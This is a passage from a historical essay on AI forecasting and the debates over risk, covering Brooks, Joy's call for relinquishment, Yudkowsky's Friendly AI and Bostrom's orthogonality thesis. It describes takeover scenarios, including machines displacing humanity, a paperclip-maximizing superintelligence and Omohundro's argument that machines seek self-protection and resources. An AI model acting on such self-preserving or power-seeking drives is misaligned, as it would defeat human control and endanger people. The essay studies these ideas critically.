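| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's, of the kind a six-year-old has | Not before 2050 |

Brooks uses "ongoing existence" to mean that no day simply repeats another. He thought that every day was a repeat for the AI systems of 2018. His earliest date for an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse is a year after Kurzweil's date for a machine that can do anything a person can.

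The dates for animals, like most in the table, are lower bounds. For a robot dog, "no earlier than 2048" is the earliest date Brooks thinks possible, not the year he expects one. Six months earlier he had put one 50 to 100 years away, between 2067 and 2117. The entry for a mouse is also a lower bound, so it doesn't mean that he had grown more hopeful since 2014, when he thought a lizard by 2044 would take spectacular luck. An early arrival would prove one of these dates wrong and show that Brooks had been too pessimistic, but no delay could prove one wrong. The entries that have come due are graded with the other dated forecasts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks himself concludes that he was "a little too optimistic".

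Later in 2018 Brooks finished a four-part essay on what researchers would need to work on to build an AGI "or even a Super Intelligence agent". But he told the writer Martin Ford that he was not afraid of superintelligence arriving soon, because "we don't have anything anywhere near as good as an insect".

### Language models in a box

Chatbots did not change his general outlook. In his January 2023 scorecard, quoted in Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots*, he expected things to go "even slower than I thought five years ago". Wladawsky-Berger (2025) lists revolutions that Brooks thought were not about to happen, including the end of coding as a job and the replacement of scientists by AI programs. Brooks had predicted that something new would dominate AI no earlier than 2023, but he admits he did not know it would be large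 language models, the systems behind chatbots.

In March 2025 he made a second set of predictions, covering the ten years to January 2036. Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, gave them no intermediate dates:

- Successful quantum computers will imitate physical systems directly, and will matter for calculations about materials and physics.
- Waymo and Zoox, owned by Google and Amazon, will decide whether driverless cars succeed in the United States. What matters most will be how often a person has to step in.
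- The dexterity of humanoid robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and walking humanoids will be unsafe near people without new kinds of mechanism.
- Researchers will try artificial neurons quite unlike the simple type that has been standard since 1960, but no clear winner will emerge.
- Language models that can explain which data led to which output will be the key to uses that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid. Developers will surround the models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", most of which nobody has invented yet.

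The last prediction brings Brooks closest to the views of the people he criticises. Vinge had doubted that people could confine a superhuman machine and still benefit from its advice. Brooks's box has a more modest purpose, to stop an unreliable program from doing something foolish. But he expects the arms races to be over the boxes, so he thinks that controlling these systems is hard, valuable and unsolved. In 2002 he had written as though people could put controls into robots simply by deciding to.

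Brooks's forecast for dexterous robot hands has barely changed. In 2008 he saw no reason why humanoid robots shouldn't have them by the middle of the century, in 2018 he hoped for them by 2040, and in 2025 he ruled them out before 2036. He has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company, Robust AI, sells warehouse robots that workers can grab and steer, and it competes with humanoid makers for the same money. He also has experience that few of his opponents can match, since one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He complains that humanoid makers film their robots on sets made to look like homes, with wide, clear walkways and no people around.

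### Four time scales

In his essay of August 2026, Brooks traced many bad forecasts to one confusion. People see one part of a technology moving fast and assume that the rest will keep up. He separates four processes:

1. Research. A new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. The first mathematical model of a neuron dates from 1943, the standard version from 1960 and the networks that won at image labelling from 2012. Language models came about a decade after that. Once an idea works, there is often a gold rush in which major improvements arrive every six months or so.
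2. Hype. This can go from nothing to everywhere in months. In the middle of 2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents, and a year later nearly every AI advertisement on the buses was for them.
3. Deployment at scale. Software typically needs 20 years or more, even though copies cost nothing. Hardware is slower. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway in 1987. In 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, and one of them had just dropped him off somewhere other than his house.
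4. Reshaping the economy. Electricity in homes, air travel and shipping containers each took more than 50 years of continuous use at scale.

A reader asked in the comments whether these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps 10 years instead of the earlier 20 to 50. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that the reader simply wished to be alive at a special moment. The question was factual, though Brooks's description may fit some enthusiasts, and Kurzweil has argued for decades that the answer is yes. Brooks could have tested it by comparing how long old and new technologies took to spread. His statement that sailing ships and containers both took "over 50 years" cannot show whether that time is getting shorter or longer.

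The essay is a strong reply to anyone who expects AI to replace most workers within a few years. It has less bearing on Good's intelligence explosion, because a machine that could design better machines would do so inside a laboratory, before factories replaced their wiring or cities replaced their taxis. By Brooks's own account, an idea that already works can improve every six months in a laboratory. To rule out an explosion, he would need his other argument, that the abilities still missing require new ideas with decades of false starts ahead of them.

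### How far Brooks moved

Brooks has never given up the belief that machines could match people. He held it in 2002, said "when" rather than "if" in 2007, and even in his longest estimates, from 2014 and 2017, was predicting how long it would take. His remark that nobody knows whether AGI can exist did not express a new doubt, since he had already made the raccoon comparison in 2002. He did, however, come to speak about the goal with less confidence.

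Brooks's estimates grew much longer after 2008. That year he allowed that the four childlike abilities might take as little as 10 years. In 2014 he wrote of centuries, and in 2017 of well over a hundred years. Part of the change comes from a higher standard, since he was now asking for volition or consciousness as well as skill. But the 2008 essay had also described AGIs with consciousness like our own and ruled them out only until 2030, so the higher standard cannot explain the whole change. The rest probably reflects whom he was answering. In 2007 and 2008 he was telling enthusiasts that the change would be slow, and from 2014 he was telling frightened people that it was too far off to fear. Research setbacks do not explain the longer estimates, because deep learning had made the field's best progress in decades during those same years.

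His reason for calm also changed. Up to 2008 he relied largely on the prospect of people merging with machines, and afterwards on superintelligence being far off. Throughout, he has argued that machines will improve gradually and that people will adjust along the way. Unlike his later reason, this argument could still hold if superintelligence arrived sooner than he predicted. It would then matter how long the "period" lasts, and Brooks has never said how many years people would need.

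## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, and the replies

Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts frightened Bill Joy, who believed them, but not Brooks, who thought they were mistaken. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had written much of Berkeley Unix, an influential operating system, and helped to design three microprocessor architectures. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) asked researchers to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge because the results might wipe out humanity.

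### How Kurzweil's book alarmed him

Joy dated his unease to autumn 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference. Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle, who told Kurzweil that people could not merge with robots because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of conscious robots as science fiction, but now he heard a strong case from an inventor he respected that they were close. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and after reading it Joy felt sure that Kurzweil had understated the chance of a bad outcome.

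A passage quoted in the book troubled Joy most. The passage describes a future in which machines can do everything better than people, and people let them make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually society becomes too complicated for people to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". If a small elite keeps control instead, it no longer needs anyone else's work, and may let the rest of humanity die out or keep them like domestic animals. The passage's author, named only on the next page, is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

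Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, but he did not explain why they would want to. Kaczynski's passage describes how machines could gain control without wanting it, as people let them make more and more decisions for the sake of convenience.

Joy found support for this in Moravec's *Robot*, which compares people to the marsupials of South America. Northern mammals wiped out almost all of those marsupials within a few thousand years of North and South America joining. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Taxes on the robots' output might support people in style, "perhaps for a long while". Joy showed these passages to his friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to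 them. Brooks later said much the same in public, but this argument did not reassure Joy.

Joy had also changed his mind about hardware. He had expected the improvement of chips to slow by about 2010, but in the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from single molecules were now practical. Joy concluded that progress could continue for another thirty years. By 2030, he thought, computers would probably be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, a doubling every 18 months, and that would be enough for the machines Kurzweil and Moravec described. His own work had not led him to expect intelligent machines, since he had never felt that he was designing one. His date for intelligent robots therefore depended, as theirs did, on the assumption that sufficiently powerful hardware would lead to intelligence.

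### Why he grouped robots with germs

Joy put robotics together with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because he thought that all of them could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". He feared a different disaster from each:

- Somebody uses genetic engineering to make a "White Plague", a disease that spreads widely but kills selectively. The name comes from a novel by Frank Herbert.
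- Microscopic machines escape from a laboratory and multiply until they have consumed the living world, an outcome known as "gray goo".
- Intelligent robots make evolved copies of themselves and become a species that displaces humanity.

Joy also worried about who could start this replication. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would require little more than knowledge, so one person or a small group could use them. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were developing these technologies for sale, so he saw no profit for anyone in publicising the dangers.

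Robots fit this group less well than germs do. Bacteria already reproduce, and a terrorist who releases them does not need them to be intelligent. A robot that reproduces needs mines, chip factories and power stations, or substitutes for them. Joy called the move from one intelligent robot to a robot species "only a small step", but did not explain how it would happen. He might have made a better case with software, which anyone can copy in seconds, but he thought runaway copying inside computers could at worst disable a machine or a network. The gradual loss of human control that Kaczynski described, which had first alarmed Joy, does not involve replication.

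### What relinquishment would require

Joy considered and rejected two alternatives to giving up dangerous research. He argued that colonising space would leave most people behind, and that the same dangers might follow the colonists. He also thought a defensive shield would be as dangerous as the technology it guarded against. Eric Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy harmful replicators. Joy objected that nothing could stop it from developing an autoimmune disorder and attacking the biosphere itself. He believed the only realistic choice left was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

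His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for anyone else to do so. The United States had recognised that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. International conventions against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. Joy thought that relinquishment would need:

- Inspections like those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering private companies and activity online as well as laboratories.
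- New protection for intellectual property, so that companies could open their work to inspectors without losing it to competitors.
- A code of conduct like the doctors' Hippocratic oath, with scientists willing to report violations at high personal cost.

He admitted that this would cost people some privacy and freedom, and that they would resist it.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested. It banned weapons but let biologists keep studying the microbes, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Joy wanted to restrict knowledge itself, in fields where, as he acknowledged, commercial and military uses are not clearly separate. He did not say what a roboticist should stop doing. An inspector could look for a forbidden virus, but much of the research that makes household robots useful would also help to make dangerous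 ones.

### The symposium at Stanford

On 1 April 2000 Joy defended his proposal at a free public symposium at Stanford University, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The organiser was Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist whose own views on AI changed much later. His announcement, which Engelbart forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (2000), described Kurzweil's and Moravec's books as often shocking but "not the works of crackpots". Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy spoke, as did John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process like natural selection. The panel also included the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, *Wired*'s Kevin Kelly, the radio astronomer Frank Drake and the computer scientist John Koza. One listener, in Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), estimated the overflow crowd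 at 700 to 800.

Hofstadter had invited nobody who thought machine intelligence impossible, so the speakers argued mainly about when it would come and how dangerous it would be. According to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), Koza said his evolved programs began producing results comparable to people's once he had one to three "brain-seconds" of computing (a brain-second is 10¹⁵ operations). But he thought evolving the equivalent of a human mind would take far more. Kelly saw robots as children whom people should train to be good citizens and eventually let go.

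Holland expected intelligent machines eventually, but not by 2100. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, an attendee's report, quotes him as saying that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law". His example was the board game Go, where adding rows and columns to the board increases the number of positions exponentially and cancels the gain from exponentially faster computers. He also said that predictions thirty years ahead had always failed unless a strong theory supported them. Like Joy, he compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, but he wanted bodies to regulate the work and discuss its dangers so that nobody made an unrecoverable mistake.

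Moravec thought that Joy's own premises made relinquishment impossible, because nobody can stop technologies that need no special materials and work on a small scale. organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* prints a talk without naming the speaker. It is almost certainly Moravec's, since it describes the same robot vacuum cleaners with the brainpower of a guppy that Kaplan's notes attribute to him. The speaker put the chance of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero", because even a tiny improvement lets one company grow at another's expense. He expected society to respond to an engineered disease as a body responds to infection, with a thousand times as many people working on a cure as had worked on the disease. He conceded that there might be considerable damage first. This is an acceptable answer if enough people survive to respond, but Joy was worried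 about disasters that might leave too few.

Merkle objected that a ban would leave the technology to "bad guys" and prevent it from saving lives. He wanted research to find out whether nanotechnology favoured attack or defence. When Joy asked him which side biological weapons favoured, Merkle said he was not sure. An audience member commenting on Slashdot recalled that when Joy asked for a show of hands about nanotechnology, around half the hall chose offence and a third defence. Merkle then asked who wanted more study, and more than two thirds raised their hands. More study does not settle the dispute, because by the time researchers had established that attack was easier, they would probably have learned how to attack.

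Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all hardware and software development. Near the end, he conceded that some caution was probably wise.

### Kurzweil's narrower version

That October, Kurzweil (2000) set out his disagreement in full in *Promise and Peril*. He wrote that he often defended Joy against critics who thought the dangers were technically impossible, and he accepted relinquishment "at the right level". But he objected to giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology, which he saw as the result of a trend towards smaller devices in every industry, pursued by many separate projects. He argued that a ban would delay treatments for cancer and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. He quoted Kaczynski again, this time on why nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad.

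Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, had drafted a guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could reproduce in a natural environment. Merkle had a design called the broadcast architecture, in which a device must get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so the copying stops if the server stops sending them. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, police surveillance and defensive technologies specific to each danger.

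Kurzweil's guideline improves on Joy's proposal by specifying exactly what an engineer should leave out. It would also prevent some of the accidents Joy feared. It would do much less to prevent deliberate harm, since a terrorist could ignore it and build a device that carries its own instructions. Catching him would require the kind of inspection Joy had described, so enforcement remains a problem. Kurzweil also named no equivalent feature to leave out of an intelligent machine. Leaving self-replication out of a robot does not limit how intelligent it becomes or how much people come to depend on it.

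Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated that their harm was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers. He answered the objection that computer viruses do not kill by saying that society would respond far more intensely to something that did. But a favourable average is weak evidence about the worst case. A company can restore its files from a backup after a bad virus, while an intense response to a lethal plague may come too late for most of the victims.

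By 2003 Kurzweil was describing the situation as a race. He said in The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) that the technologies "cannot be stopped" and that pursuing broad relinquishment would distract people from building defences. He admitted in The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* that each protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication, so the defenders would have to stay ahead throughout the century.

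Others rejected relinquishment more firmly. Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, called it a utopian fantasy that would become a "frightening dystopia" if anyone enforced it. He pointed out that governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading even though the weapons are relatively easy to detect. Joy had no good answer to that comparison. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, quoted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, argued that people cannot choose in advance which technologies to give up, since they still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society. His example is less damaging to Joy, because judging cars requires weighing many harms and benefits, while people can see that human extinction would be bad without weighing them all.

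### Whether society can apply the brakes

Joy had written that humanity was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They thought that he could not see the brakes because he was looking only at technology. Futurists of the 1950s had promised every home a nuclear power plant, they recalled, but protesters, regulators, treaties and accidents had slowed the industry drastically.

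*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) gave more cases. As late as 1974, experts predicted that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s until consumers, courts and activists turned against them. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn turned up in other crops. Brown and Duguid wrote that forecasters count "1, 2, 3, . . . one million", as if every step after the first were easy.

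The examples show that society can reject technologies that engineers are able to build. But most involve products that need customers, large sites and public permission. Governments needed large sites to build nuclear weapons, but not customers or public permission, and they built tens of thousands in the same decades that the public was turning against nuclear power plants. Joy feared small groups working without anyone's consent, and a consumer boycott would not stop them.

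Brown and Duguid addressed replication separately, arguing that nothing copies itself independently of its surroundings. People can therefore control a replicator by controlling those surroundings, as they did with disease through sanitation and health codes. They expected the first self-copying machines to be fragile and to work only in carefully managed conditions. This is a good reply to Joy's gray goo scenario, and such fragility would give society time. Their argument is less reassuring about disease. They wrote that a virus that kills too efficiently destroys its own host, which explains why such viruses tend not to last, but one could still kill a great many people first, particularly if somebody designed it to.

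Their argument about robots relied on what machines could not do at the time. They thought that robots could not learn "in any significant way", and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language or common sense. They also cited a conference at MIT in 2000 where experts, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace people, collectively answered zero. Machines that learn have since made this part of the reply obsolete. The Carnegie Mellon roboticist Raj Reddy gave a related reply that is also out of date. He doubted, in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, that society would invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities.

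Brown and Duguid agreed with Joy more than their tone suggests. They presented his remedy as individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work, though he had also asked for treaties and inspections, which are social institutions. They themselves called for "radically new institutions" and said that such warnings help prevent the disasters they predict. Their most useful addition was to warn against overreaction. Malthus's fear that population would outrun food had been used to justify harsh poor laws, and an exaggerated fear of technology might make civil liberties look like a luxury.

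### Lanier on software that does not keep up

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the forecasts that Joy had accepted. In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay for the website Edge, Lanier (2000) used the name "cybernetic totalism" for a set of beliefs he found common among his colleagues, including that people are nothing more than patterns of information and that computers will soon become the masters of life and matter. He thought the believers had confused ideal computers with real ones, which break for reasons nobody can analyse and are hard to improve because new programs have to work with old ones. He argued that somebody would have to write the software to start an intelligence explosion, and that people had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to. In his view, the believers therefore hoped that computers would somehow become intelligent by themselves.

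He also distrusted the Turing test, arguing that a computer may pass because the person has become less intelligent. His example was Americans who borrow money they do not need because a crude credit-rating program rewards borrowing.

Lanier applied the argument to Joy's biological fears too. In the text on Edge, he argued that bad software would keep feats such as near-immortality expensive. He thought this was fortunate, because if they became cheap, the terrible weapons in Joy's scenario would too. He expected a widening gap between rich and poor instead of extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier* repeats his joke that the more likely future was a "Planet of Help Desks".

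In 2000 Lanier's objection was fair against anyone who predicted the date of machine intelligence from a chart of chip speeds, and Holland had made it too. But Joy agreed that software was unreliable. He had spent twenty years trying to fix it, and he drew the opposite lesson, that people overestimate their ability to design things and should not trust themselves to design a replacement for their own species. A program full of faults can still do great harm. Lanier's argument also assumed that programmers would have to write intelligence by hand. Later progress came largely from training neural networks on examples, and these networks improved greatly as hardware did. That is close to the hope Lanier had mocked, although people still had to design the training.

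### What Joy did afterwards

Joy kept campaigning through 2000. He had already raised the subject twice at Aspen Institute events, and had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside its work on arms control. Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, noted that Joy had repeated his concerns in a CNN interview. By October Kurzweil was reporting that he and Joy had talked in public and in private, that they agreed technology "will and should progress", and that they differed only over how much to give up. This may not have been a retreat by Joy. His essay had approved of vitamin-enriched rice if its makers took proper care, and had asked researchers to give up only what was too dangerous.

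Joy did not stop his own work either. He had written that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that more reliable software made the world more dangerous, and that he could now imagine such a day coming. He stayed at Sun until 2003 and joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005. In 2006 the firm set up a $200 million fund for companies working on defences against pandemics and biological attack.

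The fund fits Joy's fear of an engineered plague, but not his belief that defences could not be ready in time and would be as dangerous as the threat. His new work does not show that he had stopped supporting relinquishment, since an investor in vaccines can still want some research to stop. But he had joined a firm that was paying for the kind of protection Kurzweil had recommended.

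## Safe design before speed: Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the 2009 AAAI panel

Joy asked researchers not to pursue some kinds of knowledge, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who had taught himself AI, came to think the danger was that nobody yet knew how to give a superintelligent machine goals that suit people. He had at first wanted to bring superintelligence about quickly, and in July 2000, three months after Joy's essay appeared, he helped found an institute to do so.

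Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, made the same worry a subject of academic study. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, examined the warnings in 2008 and 2009 and was mostly unconvinced. Within eight years, many leading researchers had signed principles that treated the warnings as serious.

### Yudkowsky in a hurry

Yudkowsky took the idea of a singularity from Vernor Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message from 1998, he recalled finding it in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. He decided at once that Vinge was right and that he would devote his life to the subject. Within months he had written an essay, "Staring Into The Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) announced it on 18 November in a message, *Sites*, which gave the essay's interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

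Yudkowsky was not worried at first about what a superintelligence would want. In 2008 he wrote a series of posts about his early mistakes, and he described this one in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, on the site Read the Sequences. When somebody asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he reasoned that he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and that nobody can explain a problem about cooperation to a chimpanzee. It therefore seemed obvious to him that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality".

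By 1997 he had an argument for this, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, also on Read the Sequences:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, so no choice is better than any other.
2. That possibility therefore drops out of any calculation about what to do, and people should act as if life has a meaning.
3. People have argued for thousands of years about what the meaning is, so the question is probably too hard for them. A superintelligence could answer it.
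4. Building one is therefore the right thing to do, if anything is. If it then wiped out humanity, that would have to be right too.

The argument assumes that a machine that discovered what is right would feel bound to do it. Yudkowsky later saw that he had been assuming "should" would motivate any mind able to understand it. A machine might know exactly what people mean by "right" and still have no reason to act on it.

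Yudkowsky also wanted to hurry because he feared that people would build weapons from nanotechnology before they had a superintelligence to protect them. Joy feared the same weapons and wanted to stop the research behind them, while Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence first. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to do this, which opened in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Brooks spoke at the institute's summit in 2007.

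### Friendly AI, and what he decided he had got wrong

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, from the same series on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalled that his first doubt came from wondering whether Brian Atkins, who was paying for the new institute, might prefer not to die even if life turned out to be meaningless. If so, Atkins and others had a reason to oppose a machine that ignored their preferences. Yudkowsky thought this was a small flaw in a nearly perfect theory. To fix it, he tried to work out what morality a programmer could write into a machine in case the machine found none for itself, which forced him to think about the details for the first time.

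*Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a very long document by Yudkowsky, treated the friendliness of a machine as a matter of design. He proposed that the machine should regard the goals its programmers had given it as attempts that might contain mistakes, so that the programmers could correct them. Eric Drexler praised the document, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But Yudkowsky still saw friendliness as a precaution, and he did not yet believe that a superintelligence could spend its existence on something pointless.

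Yudkowsky changed his mind about that in 2002, by his own account because of a science fiction story in which a physical effect, with no mind behind it, forced the future to turn out in one particular way. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains that this gave him a third case to compare with human intelligence and natural selection. All three push the future into a narrow range of outcomes, and he called anything that does so an optimization process. Neither natural selection nor the effect in the story wants anything. An optimizing machine needs a model of which actions lead to which results, and a function that scores the results. If programmers changed only the scoring function, the machine would steer towards the new target just as competently.

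Yudkowsky then reconsidered the design he had proposed in 1997. He thought that, to the extent that it was coherent at all, it would have killed everybody and turned whatever it could reach into all-purpose tools, including "computers without programs to run". The design did not specify what the tools were for.

This reply also answers Arthur Samuel's old objection to Wiener that a machine has no will of its own, since on Yudkowsky's account it does not need one. One of Yudkowsky's readers, who signed himself Roko, objected that a mind need not be an optimization process of this tidy sort, that his own was not, and that a formula's simplicity was no reason to build a machine around it. Yudkowsky agreed that people do not maximise any single score. Roko was asking whether engineers would build the dangerous machine that Yudkowsky had shown to be possible.

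The 1996 message dates from the time, but most of the rest depends on Yudkowsky's memory. He admitted he was unsure of the order of events, and one commenter placed the change about a year earlier. The direction of the change is not in doubt, though. The institute had set out to create superintelligence, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

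### Whether safety can come first

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, posted on 30 September 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he had believed for years that the future was too important to fail, much as a teenager who won't wear a seat belt believes he can't die. In late 2002 he realised he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. He compared going ahead with stepping on ground that might hide a landmine, which would go off however good the reasons for taking the step.

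He thought his rivals were making a similar mistake. When he raised the subject of friendly AI, they told him that if they slowed down to work on safety, less careful projects would beat them. He suspected that killing everyone by accident did not seem as real to them as losing the race.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, argued the rivals' case in the comments. He understood the plan as solving friendliness first and then building a powerful AGI. He objected that someone working on safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and that the safety work would probably take longer than building the first AGI, so the careful project would finish second. Another commenter replied that there is no point in finishing first unless you know that the AGI you have built will do good.

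The problem is so hard because Yudkowsky and Legg were both right. Building an unsafe machine first helps nobody, but even a perfect theory of safety is useless if another project has already switched its machine on. Two possible responses to Legg's objection are to speed up the safety work or to slow everyone else down. Yudkowsky mostly pursued the first for the next fifteen years.

Yudkowsky's view also separated him from Kurzweil and Moravec, who had based their predicted dates on advances in hardware. On his website he wrote that the kind of singularity he worked on "has little to do with Moore's Law". Faster computers might help someone build a powerful machine by trial and error, but he thought they did not help at all with making it friendly. If so, each year of progress in hardware made the problem more urgent.

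### Bostrom on intelligence and goals

In his first paper on the subject, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He reasoned much as Moravec did, from estimates of the brain's computing power, which he put at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Five years later Bostrom turned to what such a machine would do. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) contains the example that made him famous, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips and which turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Wiener's bottle factory had ruined its owner in the same way. Bostrom concluded that people should still build a superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could reduce the total risk by protecting them from other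 dangers, such as nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had given up almost the same argument the year before, because he no longer thought anybody knew how to build one safely.

Bostrom stated the principle behind the paperclips in 2012 and again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it the orthogonality thesis, using "orthogonal" to mean independent. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal the machine pursues for its own sake.

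The claim depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. If the word also covered wisdom or goodness, the thesis would be false by definition. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom borrowed an illustration from Yudkowsky to explain why people resist the idea. Covers of old science fiction magazines often showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and did not ask what the monster would find attractive. Yudkowsky had made the same mistake about morality in 1996, when he assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be drawn to what is right.

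The thesis implies that greater intelligence does not guarantee the worthwhile successors to humanity that Moravec and Minsky had hoped for. It does not predict which goals a real machine is likely to have, or explain why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would get in people's way. For that explanation, Bostrom relied on an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that most goals give a machine similar reasons to protect itself and gather resources.

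Goertzel, who had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, criticized the thesis for this gap. In a 2010 blog post he called the fear that almost any AGI would destroy humanity the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", and said nobody had published a rigorous argument for it. *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), his review of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's collected posts, accepted that strange combinations of intelligence and goals might be possible. But Goertzel denied that much could be learned from this about the machines people will actually build, because a real system acquires its goals and abilities together, from its design, its teachers and the environment it develops in. He accused both men of showing that a disaster could not be ruled out and then writing as if it were likely.

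Goertzel was right that the orthogonality thesis is too weak to support a forecast by itself. Yudkowsky answered that very few of the goals a machine could have would leave people alive and well, so a builder who doesn't know how to give it one of those goals will fail. But engineers don't pick goals at random, and a machine trained on human examples starts much closer to a safe goal than a random one does. Its goal may still be slightly wrong, and in Wiener's example of the factory owner, a small difference between what the owner asked for and what he wanted was enough to cause harm. The two sides disagree about how close a machine's goal must be to a safe one for people to survive and do well.

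### The profession looks into it

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the AAAI, commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society. The study's terms of reference, quoted by the AAAI, included the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence. The AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning, and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built the driverless car Stanley. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Brooks are not on the list.

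The members exchanged views by email and phone for several months, then met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, were careful not to overstate the similarity (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). The biologists had faced a sudden advance and had recently halted some experiments, whereas AI had progressed steadily and its researchers were openly a little disappointed with the pace.

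The panel worked in three groups:

- The first examined pace and control, including the intelligence explosion and the popular fear that people would lose control of robots.
- The second considered nearer problems. It wanted AI that protects people's privacy and can explain its reasoning, and it warned that criminals or hostile governments might use machine learning to make more capable computer viruses.
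- The third took up law and ethics, such as who is liable when a machine that makes medical decisions does unexpected harm, and what happens to people who deal with machines that only appear to care about them.

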